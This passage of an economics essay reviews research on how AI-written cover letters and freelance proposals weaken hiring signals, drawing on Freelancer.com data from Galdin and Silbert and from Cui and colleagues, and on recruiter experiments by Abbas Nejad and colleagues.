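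Gans finds that as polish takes less effort, the receiver can first benefit and then lose out. With the figures above, nobody tailors a letter if it takes three hours, because even keen applicants would spend only two. If it takes one hour, only the keen applicants tailor, and the employer can identify them. If it takes five minutes, everyone tailors, so the employer can no longer tell who is keen. An employer could therefore have gained from typewriters and word processors, which made tailoring quick enough for people who really wanted the job, and lost from AI. Letters that are easier to read also have some value in themselves, as on the clarity view, and in this model AI always increases the total amount of communication.

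The result depends on the keenest senders also being the ones the receiver wants to hear from. Gans points out that if senders with little to offer are just as eager, effort stops being a useful filter. Many job applicants fit that description. Someone whom every other employer has rejected may want the job more than a strong candidate with three offers, and a long, careful letter from such an applicant was never a reliable sign of a good hire.

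### When the employer can't see the effort

A keen applicant with access to the tool could still spend an hour on a letter, perhaps by reading the firm's recent work and rewriting the draft, but that effort would inform the employer only if the employer could notice it. In Gans's second model, the sender chooses how much effort to make, and the receiver notices it with a probability that rises with the effort. Generative AI makes any given amount of effort harder to notice, because a machine can produce text that looks as if someone had worked on it.

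In Gans's example, halving the chance that a given effort gets noticed cuts the share of serious messages that the receiver recognises to a quarter. Half of the fall comes from the receiver noticing less, and the rest from senders making less effort because it is less likely to be noticed. Neither side gains anything to offset this, unlike in the model where AI makes messages easier to read. In his newsletter piece *Do we like to read what AI writes?*, Gans argues more generally that people are more willing to read something if they can see "proof of work" in it.

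These two models lead to opposite predictions about how much employers will read, and which one applies probably depends on the job. A recruiter who wants to know whether an applicant has a driving licence and can start in March benefits from clear prose, no matter who wrote it. A professor choosing a research assistant wants evidence that the applicant has read the papers.

### Letters that applicants were already gaming

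In Spence's example, tailored letters identify suited applicants perfectly, which makes the old system look better than it was. In Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), people differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on it. An observer who sees only the result cannot separate the two, so a good letter may come from a capable applicant or from a mediocre one who knows how to write letters.

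Frankel and Kartik find that the observer learns less about the natural action, and more about gaming ability, as the rewards for a good result rise or the result becomes easier to manipulate. They discuss credit scores, school tests and web searches, but the finding also fits letters. AI tools make letters easier to manipulate. A weak job market makes interviews harder to get, which raises the reward for a good letter, so it could make letters less informative even without new tools. Researchers who compare letters from before and after ChatGPT have to account for this. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the same information to more observers can make it less useful to the original ones. For example, an applicant has more reason to polish a job-board profile that hundreds of employers can see than a letter to one firm.

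On this account, AI makes an existing problem worse, which fits the continuation view, but the effect can be large. In Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), people manipulate more when the decision-maker relies more on what they produce. Suppose that natural quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Employers who make the best use of the letters they get then give each point of letter quality a weight of 0.68, and their average error is 0.32. If letters become twice as easy to manipulate, employers cut the weight to 0.50, but their average error still rises to 0.50.

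An employer could do somewhat better by giving letters even less weight than seems sensible. With a weight of 0.42, the error is 0.46. Applicants would have less reason to dress up their letters, and the employer would gain more from the extra honesty than it lost by not making full use of the letters. But the employer has to stick to the policy. Once the more honest letters arrive, it will be tempted to give them more weight, and if applicants expect that, they will go back to polishing.

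One firm among thousands can't make cover letters more honest by deliberately undervaluing them, because applicants write for employers in general. The firm would just lose good candidates to its competitors. Frankel and Kartik make the same argument about banks that use credit scores and colleges that use test scores. A job board that ranks applications for all its employers could do better by committing to a ranking that gives polish little weight, because its applicants do write for that board.

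## What changed on Freelancer.com when proposals could be generated

Freelancer.com is already a board of roughly this kind. It ranks applications by workers' records on the site and ignores what they write, so a good proposal helps only if an employer reads it and cares. The site's data also show whom the employer hired and how the job went, so economists can check whether employers could learn anything from proposals before ChatGPT, and whether they still could once a machine could write them.

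### The site and its proposal writer

Employers use Freelancer.com to hire people for small digital tasks, such as fixing a website. The employers are most often in the United States and the workers in India. In the 2024 financial year, a completed job paid $334 on average.

Freelancer.com introduced its AI Bid Writer, a one-click tool for drafting proposals, on 19 April 2023 without announcing it beforehand. It came with the Plus membership, which cost $8.95 a month, and with more expensive plans. Galdin and Silbert tried it with one of their own profiles on a job collecting data from public directories. The resulting proposal presented doctoral study in economics as good preparation for the work and promised "excellence in data mining and analysis". Employers could not see whether a worker had used the tool or even had access to it.

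According to Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the two economists began working with the site's data in January 2022, with no plan to study AI, and noticed that workers who sent specific, detailed proposals tended to get the job. After ChatGPT came out that November, they could see whether the pattern held.

### Measuring how closely a proposal fits the job

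Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. All were fixed-price jobs that involved some coding, with budgets of $30 to $250. About 33,000 of the jobs were posted before ChatGPT was released.

To measure tailoring, they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, read proposals alongside their job posts and answer nine questions about each, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each answer. Five questions are about the particular job. They ask whether the worker has read the post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood how difficult the task is, and offered a plan or a pertinent question. The other four are about qualities that a template letter can have too: relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific points count double:

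score = 18/28 × (2 × job-specific points + generic points)

A proposal can earn up to 10 job-specific points and 8 generic ones, for a maximum of 18. Galdin and Silbert compared the model's scores with human readers' scores on a small sample and found that the model differed from a person no more than two people differed from each other.

Galdin and Silbert also had to account for copying. Some workers paste the same proposal into many applications, and a language model that sees only one copy may wrongly score it as tailored. If a proposal differed by less than 4% from another by the same worker, they set its job-specific points to zero, so it could score at most 5.1, however well written it was.

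The paper doesn't report how many proposals this rule caught, but the scores give some idea of how formulaic proposals on the site were. The median score before ChatGPT was 3.9, so half of proposals earned no more than three of the ten job-specific points. On this site, at least, the continuation view is right that employers were used to generic applications.

Two proposals from before ChatGPT show what earns a high score. An employer wanted an online shop where customers could design their own blankets. One worker spent 33 seconds on a proposal that listed programming languages and promised to build the site "exactly with the functionality that you need". It scored 6.0. Another spent a little over two minutes and, in broken English, went through the options the shop would need, such as colours, added text and uploaded photos, and asked whether a ready-made theme would do. That proposal scored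 14.8.

### What employers rewarded before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, 77.5% of the proposals that Galdin and Silbert could time took less than two minutes, measured from the worker's first click on the job post until they applied. Kessler says a good cover letter used to take hours. Even at the site's faster pace, a proposal's score rose by about 0.4 points on average when the same worker spent twice as long on it.

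The highest-scoring proposals won the job nearly four times as often as the average one. To isolate the proposal's effect, Galdin and Silbert estimated how employers weighed the score against the price, the worker's reputation and country, and when they applied, among the applications that employers seem to have looked at. Dividing the weight on the score by the weight on the price gives the score's value in dollars. One more point was worth about $9.20, and a score one standard deviation higher (the gap between a typical proposal and a fairly good one) helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. That was a large reward for a minute or two of work, since the average winning bid was $113.

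Employers mostly rewarded job-specific content. Galdin and Silbert estimated that one standard deviation of job-specific points was worth $26.92 to employers, and one of generic points $6.58. They call the second figure statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate is seven times its standard error, so it is better to say that employers valued generic polish a little. On the clarity view, employers should have paid for clear prose and a good summary of skills even when these weren't tailored to the job, but they paid about four times as much for evidence that the worker had engaged with their job.

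Employers had good reason to favor higher-scoring proposals. Among workers who got the job, each extra point on the score went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. About 40% of this link disappeared once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time a worker had spent on the application, which itself strongly predicted five-star work. Proposals apparently worked as Spence argued they should. Employers used the text to infer effort they could not see, and workers who put in more effort tended to do the job well. The figures cover only workers whom employers chose. Someone hired despite a poor proposal probably had some other strength, so the true link may have been stronger.

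The Freelancer.com data are much better evidence of whether letters carried information than surveys of recruiters about their own habits. Most proposals were generic and most took under two minutes, but a careful minority stood out, and employers were right to notice them.

### What the score was worth afterwards

To study the period after ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert focused on jobs posted after 26 March 2024. By then the AI Bid Writer had been out for nearly a year, and employers and workers had had time to adjust. The dollar values in the table cover only applications that employers seem to have looked at.

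| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value of one more point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Value of one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one standard deviation of reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of five-star work, per point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the earlier average. One worker spent 31 seconds applying to build a website for a car finance company. The tool's proposal promised a "functional money-spinning asset" and scored 14.8, the same as the careful reply about blankets. A rival's proposal, which took more than two minutes and was written without the tool, scored 10.9.

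The more time a worker spent on an application written with the tool, the lower its score tended to be. For applications written without it, extra time still helped, but a little less than before.

Galdin and Silbert also followed the same workers over time to rule out changes in who was applying as the explanation. Average scores were steady until April 2023 and jumped when the site launched its tool. Employers seem to have started adjusting before then. Before ChatGPT, scoring three points higher was associated with a 30% to 40% better chance of winning the job. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT came out and fell to about 10% after April 2023.

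Scores on Freelancer.com had also spread out, so a smaller reward per point does not by itself prove that employers learned less from letters. The value of a standard deviation is a fairer comparison. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a letter one standard deviation better raises the employer's estimate of a worker in proportion to the correlation between letter quality and expertise. If employers still cared as much about ability and price as before, the fall in that value from $25.67 to $14.85 implies that the correlation they perceived dropped by about 42%.

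Proposals differed more than before, which is also evidence against the common complaint that AI makes all applications look the same. But employers could learn less from the differences.

Among completed jobs, too, a higher score was not associated with a higher chance of five-star work after March 2024. The sample is much smaller, at 1,659 jobs against 8,185, but it is large enough to rule out a link even a third as strong as the earlier one.

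The time a worker spent on an application still predicted five-star work almost as well as before. Careful workers were still better, but employers could no longer identify them from the text. If the text had stopped predicting good work because language models helped weak programmers do better work, the time spent should have stopped predicting it too.

### Comparing workers with and without the tool

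Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because so much else changed in 2023. Cui and colleagues, who also had data from the site, relied on the fact that only some members could use the AI Bid Writer. The revised version of their paper covers 5.8 million bids on more than 100,000 jobs in PHP (a web programming language) and internet marketing, from three months before the tool's launch to five months after.

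Tailoring is scored from 0 to 1 by counting the words that a letter shares with the job post, with more weight on rarer words. This is cruder than a reader's marks because a worker can score well by copying phrases from the post. The score does reflect whether a letter is about the job, but not how polite it is. For a job adding a scrolling section to a website, two AI-written letters scored 0.54 and 0.35. A third worker, who wrote without the tool, noted that the demo site looked easy, signed off with "Plz chat now bro!" and scored 0.34. A smooth letter that could have gone to any employer scored 0.001.

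The comparison subtracts the change among workers without access from the change among workers with access, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. Cui and colleagues included only workers who were active both before and after the launch and whose access did not change, leaving 18,248 people. Before the launch, the two groups tailored their letters to a similar degree, but the group with access sent about 19 bids per active week, compared with about two in the other group.

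One complication is that OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, five weeks earlier. Busy, paying members may have started using it sooner than others. Cui and colleagues account for this, but they have to assume that any difference had settled within a month.

Access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was small because workers with access used the tool for only about 19% of their letters. For letters written with it, the estimated gain was about 1.3 standard deviations. Among workers who tried the tool, nearly half used it for less than a tenth of their bids, and about a quarter used it for more than nine-tenths.

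Workers whose earlier letters had been the least tailored gained the most. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, employers are harmed when the boost goes mainly to weaker applicants. Tailoring letters and programming are different skills, but Galdin and Silbert's five-star results suggest that workers on this site who were good at one tended to be good at the other.

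It is unclear whether the better letters helped the workers who sent them. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cui and colleagues reported that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback, which on this site means a private message from the employer. They estimated that using the tool raised that chance by 51%, but the evidence was statistically weak. The revised version puts the gain at 44% and no longer treats it as a robust finding. The gain disappears if one allows that, even without the tool, the two groups of workers might have drifted apart by as much as they did before the launch. The effect on tailoring holds up under the same test.

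There is another reason to doubt the callback gain. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. Before the launch, letters that were more tailored by that amount had a callback chance about 0.65 percentage points higher, but the estimated gain from using the tool is 3.2 points, five times as much. Either the tool improved letters in ways the scale doesn't measure, such as better English, or the estimate is too high.

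### Employers discounted everybody's letters

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the already weaker link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Cui and colleagues find the same drop at every level of tailoring, so it can't be explained only by many letters moving into a range where extra tailoring never mattered much. The drop came in the first month and lasted.

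Before the launch, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in which bids got a callback, and afterwards it explained 0.01%. Such low figures are normal when employers contact only about 7% of bidders and do so for many reasons. A tailored letter improved a worker's odds but did not determine whether they got a callback.

The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the site's tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Cui and colleagues take the second drop as a sign that employers had come to trust tailored letters less in general, because they could not tell who had used the tool. If so, workers who had benefited from reading the job post and writing a careful reply by hand got less credit for it because others could generate their letters.

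The 36% may overstate the harm to honest writers, because some workers who didn't use the site's button may have written their letters with ChatGPT instead.

Cui and colleagues think the steeper fall for assisted letters suggests that employers could sometimes recognise them. If they did, they don't seem to have held it against the workers. Galdin and Silbert found that, among proposals with the same score, price and reputation, employers in 2024 preferred those written with the site's tool by as much as they would have preferred a bid about $23 lower. That preference may partly reflect the workers themselves, since those who pay for membership may be better in ways that the data don't show. Still, employers seem to have stopped giving credit for tailoring, but they don't seem to have penalised machine-written prose.

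Experienced employers reacted more strongly. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired someone on the site before the launch, and by 29% among the rest. Few employers could have learned from their own hires, as they do in Spence's account, because most employers on Freelancer.com hire only once. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers who had sorted through applications before the launch were more likely to notice a sudden increase in polished letters. Newcomers could still have guessed from the news, or from the applications they received, that letters had become easier to produce.

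Employers turned to workers' past jobs and reviews instead. The link between a worker's review score and callbacks grew by 22%, while the weight employers gave to price hardly changed. Galdin and Silbert's figures show the same shift a year later, with the value of one standard deviation of reputation rising from $27.96 to $46.24. A work history is difficult to fake, but new workers don't have one.

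Employers may still notice some of the effort a worker puts into an AI-written letter. Workers sent more than 75% of the letters written with the tool within a minute of the click. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Workers probably edit more when they suit the job or want it badly, so the editing may not have caused the difference. In Galdin and Silbert's data, AI drafts that workers spent longer on also had lower tailoring scores. Employers may have been responding to something that neither measure captures, such as a detail the tool would not have known.

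### A simulated market without the signal

The changes described so far don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers. Galdin and Silbert cannot observe workers' ability directly, so they built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market, estimated it from the site's data and then removed the proposals from the model.

In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, meaning the lowest payment they would accept. The worker chooses a bid and an amount of effort to put into the proposal:

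expected gain = chance of winning × (bid − cost of the job) − cost of effort

cost of effort = effort² ÷ (2 × exp(ability))

Doubling a worker's effort quadruples the burden, and the same effort is less of a burden for a more able worker. Employers see the bid, the proposal and the worker's record, guess the worker's ability from these and choose the best value for money.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how much a lower bid or more effort improved a worker's chances. They used these estimates to infer each worker's ability from their effort, and their cost of doing the job from their bid. If a worker spent two minutes where others in the same position spent 30 seconds, the model treats effort as easier for that worker and assigns a higher ability. By this measure, employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. Proposal scores had a correlation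 of 0.55 with ability. A worker's country, reputation and time of arrival explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Next they simulated a market in which writing takes no effort, so employers learn nothing from proposals, with everything else as it was before ChatGPT. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The largest drop, 24%, was among able workers who needed high pay, since they could no longer show why they were worth the money. Employers hired low-ability workers who needed high pay 39% more often, though from a low base.

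Workers had to compete on price instead, and the average winning bid fell by about 5%, from $108 to $103. More able workers had slightly higher costs, so they had less room to cut their bids. Newcomers' chances of being hired fell by about 7%, while those of workers with the best reputations rose by 2%.

Employers hired weaker workers but paid them less, and their overall gain from using the site rose by less than 1%. For workers as a group, the gain fell by 4%, even counting the effort they saved on writing.

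The direction of these results follows from how the model defines ability. It treats ability as whatever makes effort easy, so removing the reward for effort must hurt able workers. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge this and emphasize the size of the loss. The definition has some support, since workers the model rates as able were more likely to earn five stars, but it covers only the part of a worker's quality that used to show up in proposals.

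### Why hiring in the real market barely changed

Cui and colleagues found no damage in the real market after the launch. The shares of jobs that led to a callback, a hire and a completed task stayed level, as did the average bid, the average winning bid and the spread of bids for each job.

This finding is compatible with the simulation, because the simulation removes the signal completely and the real market kept part of it. In 2023, the link between tailoring and callbacks was still about half as strong as before, and in 2024, employers still valued a higher score. The data from Cui and colleagues also end in mid-September 2023, when the site's tool was five months old and workers used it to write only about 17% of all letters.

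The two papers also measure different things. In the simulation, the share of jobs that employers filled fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to see in weekly figures. The harm is in who gets the work, and Cui and colleagues don't measure that. They count completed jobs, which mediocre programmers can also deliver. We would therefore expect steady hiring and completion even if the simulation were right about ability.

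Pay is a better test because the simulation predicts a visible fall in it. Cui and colleagues found no fall in the first five months. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid fell almost 5%, from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after it. That is close to the simulated figure, but competition among workers and the tasks on offer also changed over those years, so the match may be a coincidence.

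Work histories probably made up for part of the loss. Cui and colleagues think that employers kept hiring at the same rate because reviews partly replaced letters. Galdin and Silbert's estimate that visible traits explain only 3% of ability seems to conflict with this, but their measure of ability leaves out any quality that doesn't show in proposals. Workers with better reputations were more likely to earn five stars both before and after ChatGPT, so employers had some reason to rely on records. But employers learned about different qualities from records than from letters, and they learned nothing about workers who had no record.

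The evidence suggests that employers on this site lost information about applicants but little or no money. Good workers lost more, especially new ones who had relied on a careful proposal to make up for having no reviews.

### How far short freelance jobs generalise

Other employers may not get the same savings. Workers on Freelancer.com name their price, so an employer who can no longer identify the best workers at least pays less. A company that advertises a job at a set salary pays the same whether it hires well or badly, so it would bear more of the loss itself if its cover letters had been as informative as the proposals were.

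Reviews on the site are also unusually easy to find, and they come from earlier employers on similar tasks. Most employers elsewhere have only a résumé, which the applicant wrote, and perhaps a reference. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of information to be worse where records like these reviews are missing, such as for first-time job-seekers and college applicants.

An ordinary employer checks candidates more thoroughly than a Freelancer.com client does. A freelance job worth about $100 doesn't justify three interviews, and a bad choice lasts only as long as the task. A firm hiring a permanent employee will meet several candidates, and may learn in an hour what it used to guess from the letter. If letters became less informative, the harm to the firm would be more in wasted interview time and good candidates it never met than in bad hires.

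It is also unclear how useful ordinary cover letters were to employers before AI could write them. They took longer to write than a two-minute freelance proposal, so a good one should have revealed more about the applicant. But freelance employers have to look at proposals to choose anybody, whereas many recruiters admit to skipping cover letters, and a letter that nobody reads is no less useful when AI writes it.

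Free members of Freelancer.com could send only six bids a month and Plus members 100, so the tool could not increase the number of bids without limit. Job-seekers elsewhere have no such quota, and employers there may receive more letters as well as less informative ones.

Galdin and Silbert add that the outcome depends on how crowded the market is. Where workers can easily find jobs, they have less reason to oversell themselves and could use AI to explain what kind of work they want, which would help both them and employers. Freelancer.com is a crowded market, with dozens of people bidding for a typical job. Many graduate jobs are also crowded, so the freelance results are probably a fair guide to how AI affects cover letters for those jobs, though not necessarily to the cost for employers.

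## Experiments in which recruiters judged assisted letters

Workers on Freelancer.com chose whether to use the AI Bid Writer, so those who used it may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't show. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which letters get a tool's help. Researchers can also control what recruiters know about that help, and study applications for graduate jobs instead of short coding tasks.

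### A cover-letter contest for graduate jobs

In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad and colleagues ran a contest for 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities who were in their last semester and looking for work. Each student had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The best letters won prizes of up to €500, and recruiters could ask for an introduction to strong candidates.

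The researchers gave about half of the students, chosen at random, a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts and access to ChatGPT 3.5, then the best free version. The others had a lesson on LinkedIn and no access to language models. In the first group, 95% used ChatGPT. In the second, 18% tried to open it but couldn't.

Two recruiters from the company read each letter with the student's CV. They marked five aspects of the letter and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite the student to an interview. Their manager had told them the exercise was testing whether the firm's recruiters judged consistently, so they had no particular reason to look for AI text.

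| Part of the letter | Gain with ChatGPT (standard deviations) | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole letter | 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.45 |
| Opening | 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.49 |
| Closing | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.50 |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.45 |
| Motivation | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.38 |
| Experience | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.29 |

A gain of 0.22 standard deviations would move a typical letter ahead of about 59% of unassisted ones. Poor letters gained the most, with the opening improving by 0.43 standard deviations at the 10th percentile of quality and only 0.08 at the 90th. ChatGPT therefore narrowed the gap between weak and strong letters, as the distinct-problem view predicts.

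However, students with ChatGPT did not get noticeably better interview ratings. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to what recruiters cared about. Interview ratings correlated most closely with the marks for motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT did not clearly improve either. It cut spelling and grammar errors by about 37%, but it also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

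On this account, ChatGPT 3.5 worked much like a good template, improving the parts of a letter that could go to any employer and doing little for the part specific to one employer. That fits the continuation view, but 137 letters are too few to establish it. The gain for motivation is only slightly smaller than the gain for the opening, and the two ranges overlap almost completely, so ChatGPT may have helped both about equally. The interview result is even less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from ChatGPT cutting the odds of a higher interview rating by a quarter to more than doubling them. Cui and colleagues could not settle the question either, though they had real callbacks from Freelancer.com.

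In 73% of the conversations, the students asked ChatGPT to write or improve the motivation section, and in 85% they used it to find out about the company. They also ran about half as many Google searches as the other students. So by 2024 ChatGPT was already doing part of the research that used to show an applicant's interest.

### Whether newer models write better personal sections

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and a better model might write a convincing motivation section. Kessler's applicants all discuss his research, which suggests that newer tools can, but he is only one reader with one kind of vacancy.

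The best recent evidence on personal writing comes from university admissions. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), most applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that AI had mainly written, although the rules forbade it. AI improved the essays, particularly their mechanics, much as it did in the Dutch contest, but applicants who used it seemed to be penalized. The researchers identified AI text with commercial detection software and warn that other differences between applicants may explain the penalty.

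Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models, most recent, write 5,500 letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. On a scale where 1 means identical, letters by the same model had a similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 when they were for the same job and 0.46 to 0.54 when they were for different jobs. So all the models tailored their letters to the job. Almost all of them also used simpler language for candidates who suited the job better. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the models use more elaborate prose to make up for a weaker match. If so, a plain letter might still be a weak sign of fit, but other AI models marked these letters, and a human recruiter might not notice the difference.

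None of this evidence comes from recruiters grading the motivation section of a letter written by a newer model, so newer models may or may not still have the weakness that Abbas Nejad and colleagues reported.

### Recognising AI text

Recruiters could limit the damage if they recognised assisted letters and judged them separately. To test this, Abbas Nejad and colleagues took 12 letters from the contest, all for the same job. Students had written six with ChatGPT and six without, and each set contained two weak, two middling and two strong letters. In November 2024, 401 human resources workers, most of them in Britain, each judged five of the letters. The researchers hired them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

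Researchers told one group of recruiters nothing about ChatGPT. They told another group that some letters had been written with its help and asked them to guess which. The guesses were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Confident recruiters were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Younger recruiters were more confident than older ones, but not detectably more accurate. On average, recruiters believed that 61% of applicants used language models.

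This experiment leaves out a clue that recruiters often mention, the similarity between letters. Berwick complained that 40 letters out of 50 seemed to come from the same machine, and someone who reads 50 letters may notice repeated phrases that a reader of five would miss. The students also had time to edit ChatGPT's text.

Newer models don't seem to have made AI writing easier to detect. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers identified 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the AI-altered ones, because they tended to assume that a person had written them. They recognised 49% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 37% of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller and less capable model. Instructing the models not to sound like AI made little difference.

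If employers on Freelancer.com were not much better at this, that would explain why tailoring lost some of its value there even in letters written without the site's tool.

### What changes when recruiters know

The researchers told a third group of recruiters exactly which letters students had written with ChatGPT. This did not detectably change the marks for weak and middling letters, but it made recruiters more willing to interview the writers of middling letters they knew were unassisted. The clearest differences were among the strong letters. The table gives their average marks, in standard deviations relative to strong unassisted letters read by recruiters who had been told nothing.

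| What recruiters knew | Strong letters without ChatGPT | Strong letters with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about ChatGPT | 0 | −0.48 |
| That some letters had help | −0.16 | −0.44 |
| Exactly which letters had help | +0.09 | −0.35 |

Recruiters did not mark assisted letters down when they learned about the help. They rated strong unassisted letters 0.25 standard deviations higher when they knew the student had worked alone than when they knew only that some letters had help. Abbas Nejad and colleagues describe this as a reward for writing without a language model.

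Another possible reading of the table is that suspicion of AI lowered the ratings of strong letters, and certainty that they were unassisted then restored them. Recruiters who knew that a strong letter was unassisted rated it only slightly higher than recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT, and that difference could easily be chance. The fall of 0.16 under suspicion is also within the margin of error, although the interview ratings for these letters fell too. On either reading, an applicant who writes a good letter alone benefits if the employer can be sure of it.

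The gap between the two columns means less than it seems, because there were only four strong letters, two of each kind. Recruiters who knew nothing about ChatGPT preferred the unassisted pair by 0.48 standard deviations, so those two letters may just have been better by chance.

The experiment could also have missed a small penalty for using AI. *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* (Abbas Nejad, 2024), the trial's registration, estimated that it could reliably detect only differences above a threshold between 0.15 and 0.34 standard deviations. Other studies did find a penalty. Wiles and colleagues cite a 2022 laboratory experiment by Weiss and others, in which readers who knew an applicant had used AI thought the applicant less competent and less warm. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites work by Schilke and Reimann showing that people have less trust in those who admit to using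 AI. In its own test, AI models reviewed research papers and did not mark a paper down significantly for stating that its authors had used AI as a writing aid.

In the Dutch experiment, 49% of recruiters wanted applicants to have to disclose their use of language models. Researchers who had watched the students write told these recruiters which students had used one, but in ordinary hiring the employer has only the applicant's word for it. If a strong letter earns more credit when the recruiter believes it is unassisted, and the recruiter can't check, applicants who used AI have a reason to deny it. "I wrote this myself" is then as easy to claim and as hard to verify as "I am highly motivated".

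*The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, a field experiment registered at the University of Michigan, is designed to vary separately whether applicants for a research assistant job used AI and whether recruiters think they did. This would show how much of any penalty comes from the text and how much from recruiters' belief that applicants used AI.

### How much worse the matches become

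Abbas Nejad and colleagues also estimated what assisted letters might cost the economy. In their model, the best firms want the best workers, because a strong firm gains more from a strong worker than a weak firm does. Firms can't see ability, so they rank workers by the quality of their letters. Based on the contest, the researchers assume that a language model closes 39% of the gap between a letter and the best possible one, so poor letters improve most.

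Suppose letters get marks out of ten. The tool closes 39% of the gap between a letter's mark and ten, so a letter that would have earned 4 earns about 6.3. An employer that sees a 6.3 letter doesn't know whether the applicant writes at that level or at 4, so it guesses something in between. Some workers who write at 4 then get jobs better suited to workers who write at 6.3, and those stronger writers end up at weaker firms.

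When about half of applicants use the tool, as in the experiments, the value that workers and firms produce together falls by about 0.4%. The loss peaks at 0.8% when about 80% use it, then shrinks. If everyone uses the tool, there is no loss, because the employer knows that every letter scoring 6.3 would have scored 4 without it.

That last result depends on the tool giving exactly the same improvement to any two applicants who would have written equally good letters alone. In practice, one may write better prompts or spend longer correcting the draft. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the boost varies between people, so employers usually go on making more mistakes even when everyone has the tool. The loss may therefore persist as AI use becomes universal.

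Another assumption, that employers see only the letter, makes the estimate too high for most firms, which have CVs and interviews too. The loss would also be smaller if stronger applicants used the tool most. On the other hand, the estimate reflects what ChatGPT 3.5 could do, and a tool that closes more of the gap would make letters less informative. No single employer would notice a loss of less than 1% in its own hiring, but across a whole economy it would be a large sum.

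### Telling experts from bluffers

The Dutch students' contest can't show whether recruiters judged them correctly, because nobody knew how well the students would have done the jobs. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, from spring and summer 2023, the researchers knew who had the relevant experience, so they could check the evaluators' judgments. They recruited 343 writers and 801 evaluators on Prolific. About half took part in a hiring experiment and the rest in a similar one where entrepreneurs pitched business ideas to investors.

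Writers in the hiring experiment had worked in either data science or management consulting, but not both. They wrote one pitch, similar to a cover letter, for a job in each field, so they were bluffing in one of them. They wrote each pitch alone and then rewrote it with ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring experience in the field each read eight pitches, knowing which ones had been rewritten with ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that the writer had worked in that field.

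ChatGPT raised the language from the level of a high-school senior to that of a college senior, but the evaluators' average rating rose only from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5. Ratings also became more alike. Evaluators put the average probability that a writer was experienced at 45% with or without ChatGPT, but their errors in judging which writers were experienced were 4% to 9% higher with it. They also said they would pay 6% to 9% more for a background check, or for market research in the case of business ideas, although these payments were hypothetical.

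The 4% figure measures how unsure the evaluators were. This would equal their actual error only if their confidence was justified, and it wasn't. The 9% figure uses the logarithm of the squared error, which gives a change in a small error more weight than an equal change in a large one. The average squared error itself rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluators did worse than if they had answered 50% for every letter, which would have given an error of 0.25.

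Without ChatGPT, evaluators were almost exactly right about 22% of the letters and badly wrong about 17%. With it, they were almost exactly right about 19% and badly wrong about 16%. Evaluators mostly became more hesitant, which reduced their good judgments more than their bad ones.

These letters revealed little about experience in the first place. Over the whole experiment, evaluators gave 36% of the real experts and 32% of the bluffers a better than 60% chance of being experts. This supports the continuation view, because AI can't remove much information from letters that contained so little. But the experiment probably understates how informative real letters are, because the researchers asked every writer to sound like an expert, whereas many unqualified people would never apply for a consulting job. The assisted letter was also always a second draft, so some of the improvement may have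 come from the extra time.

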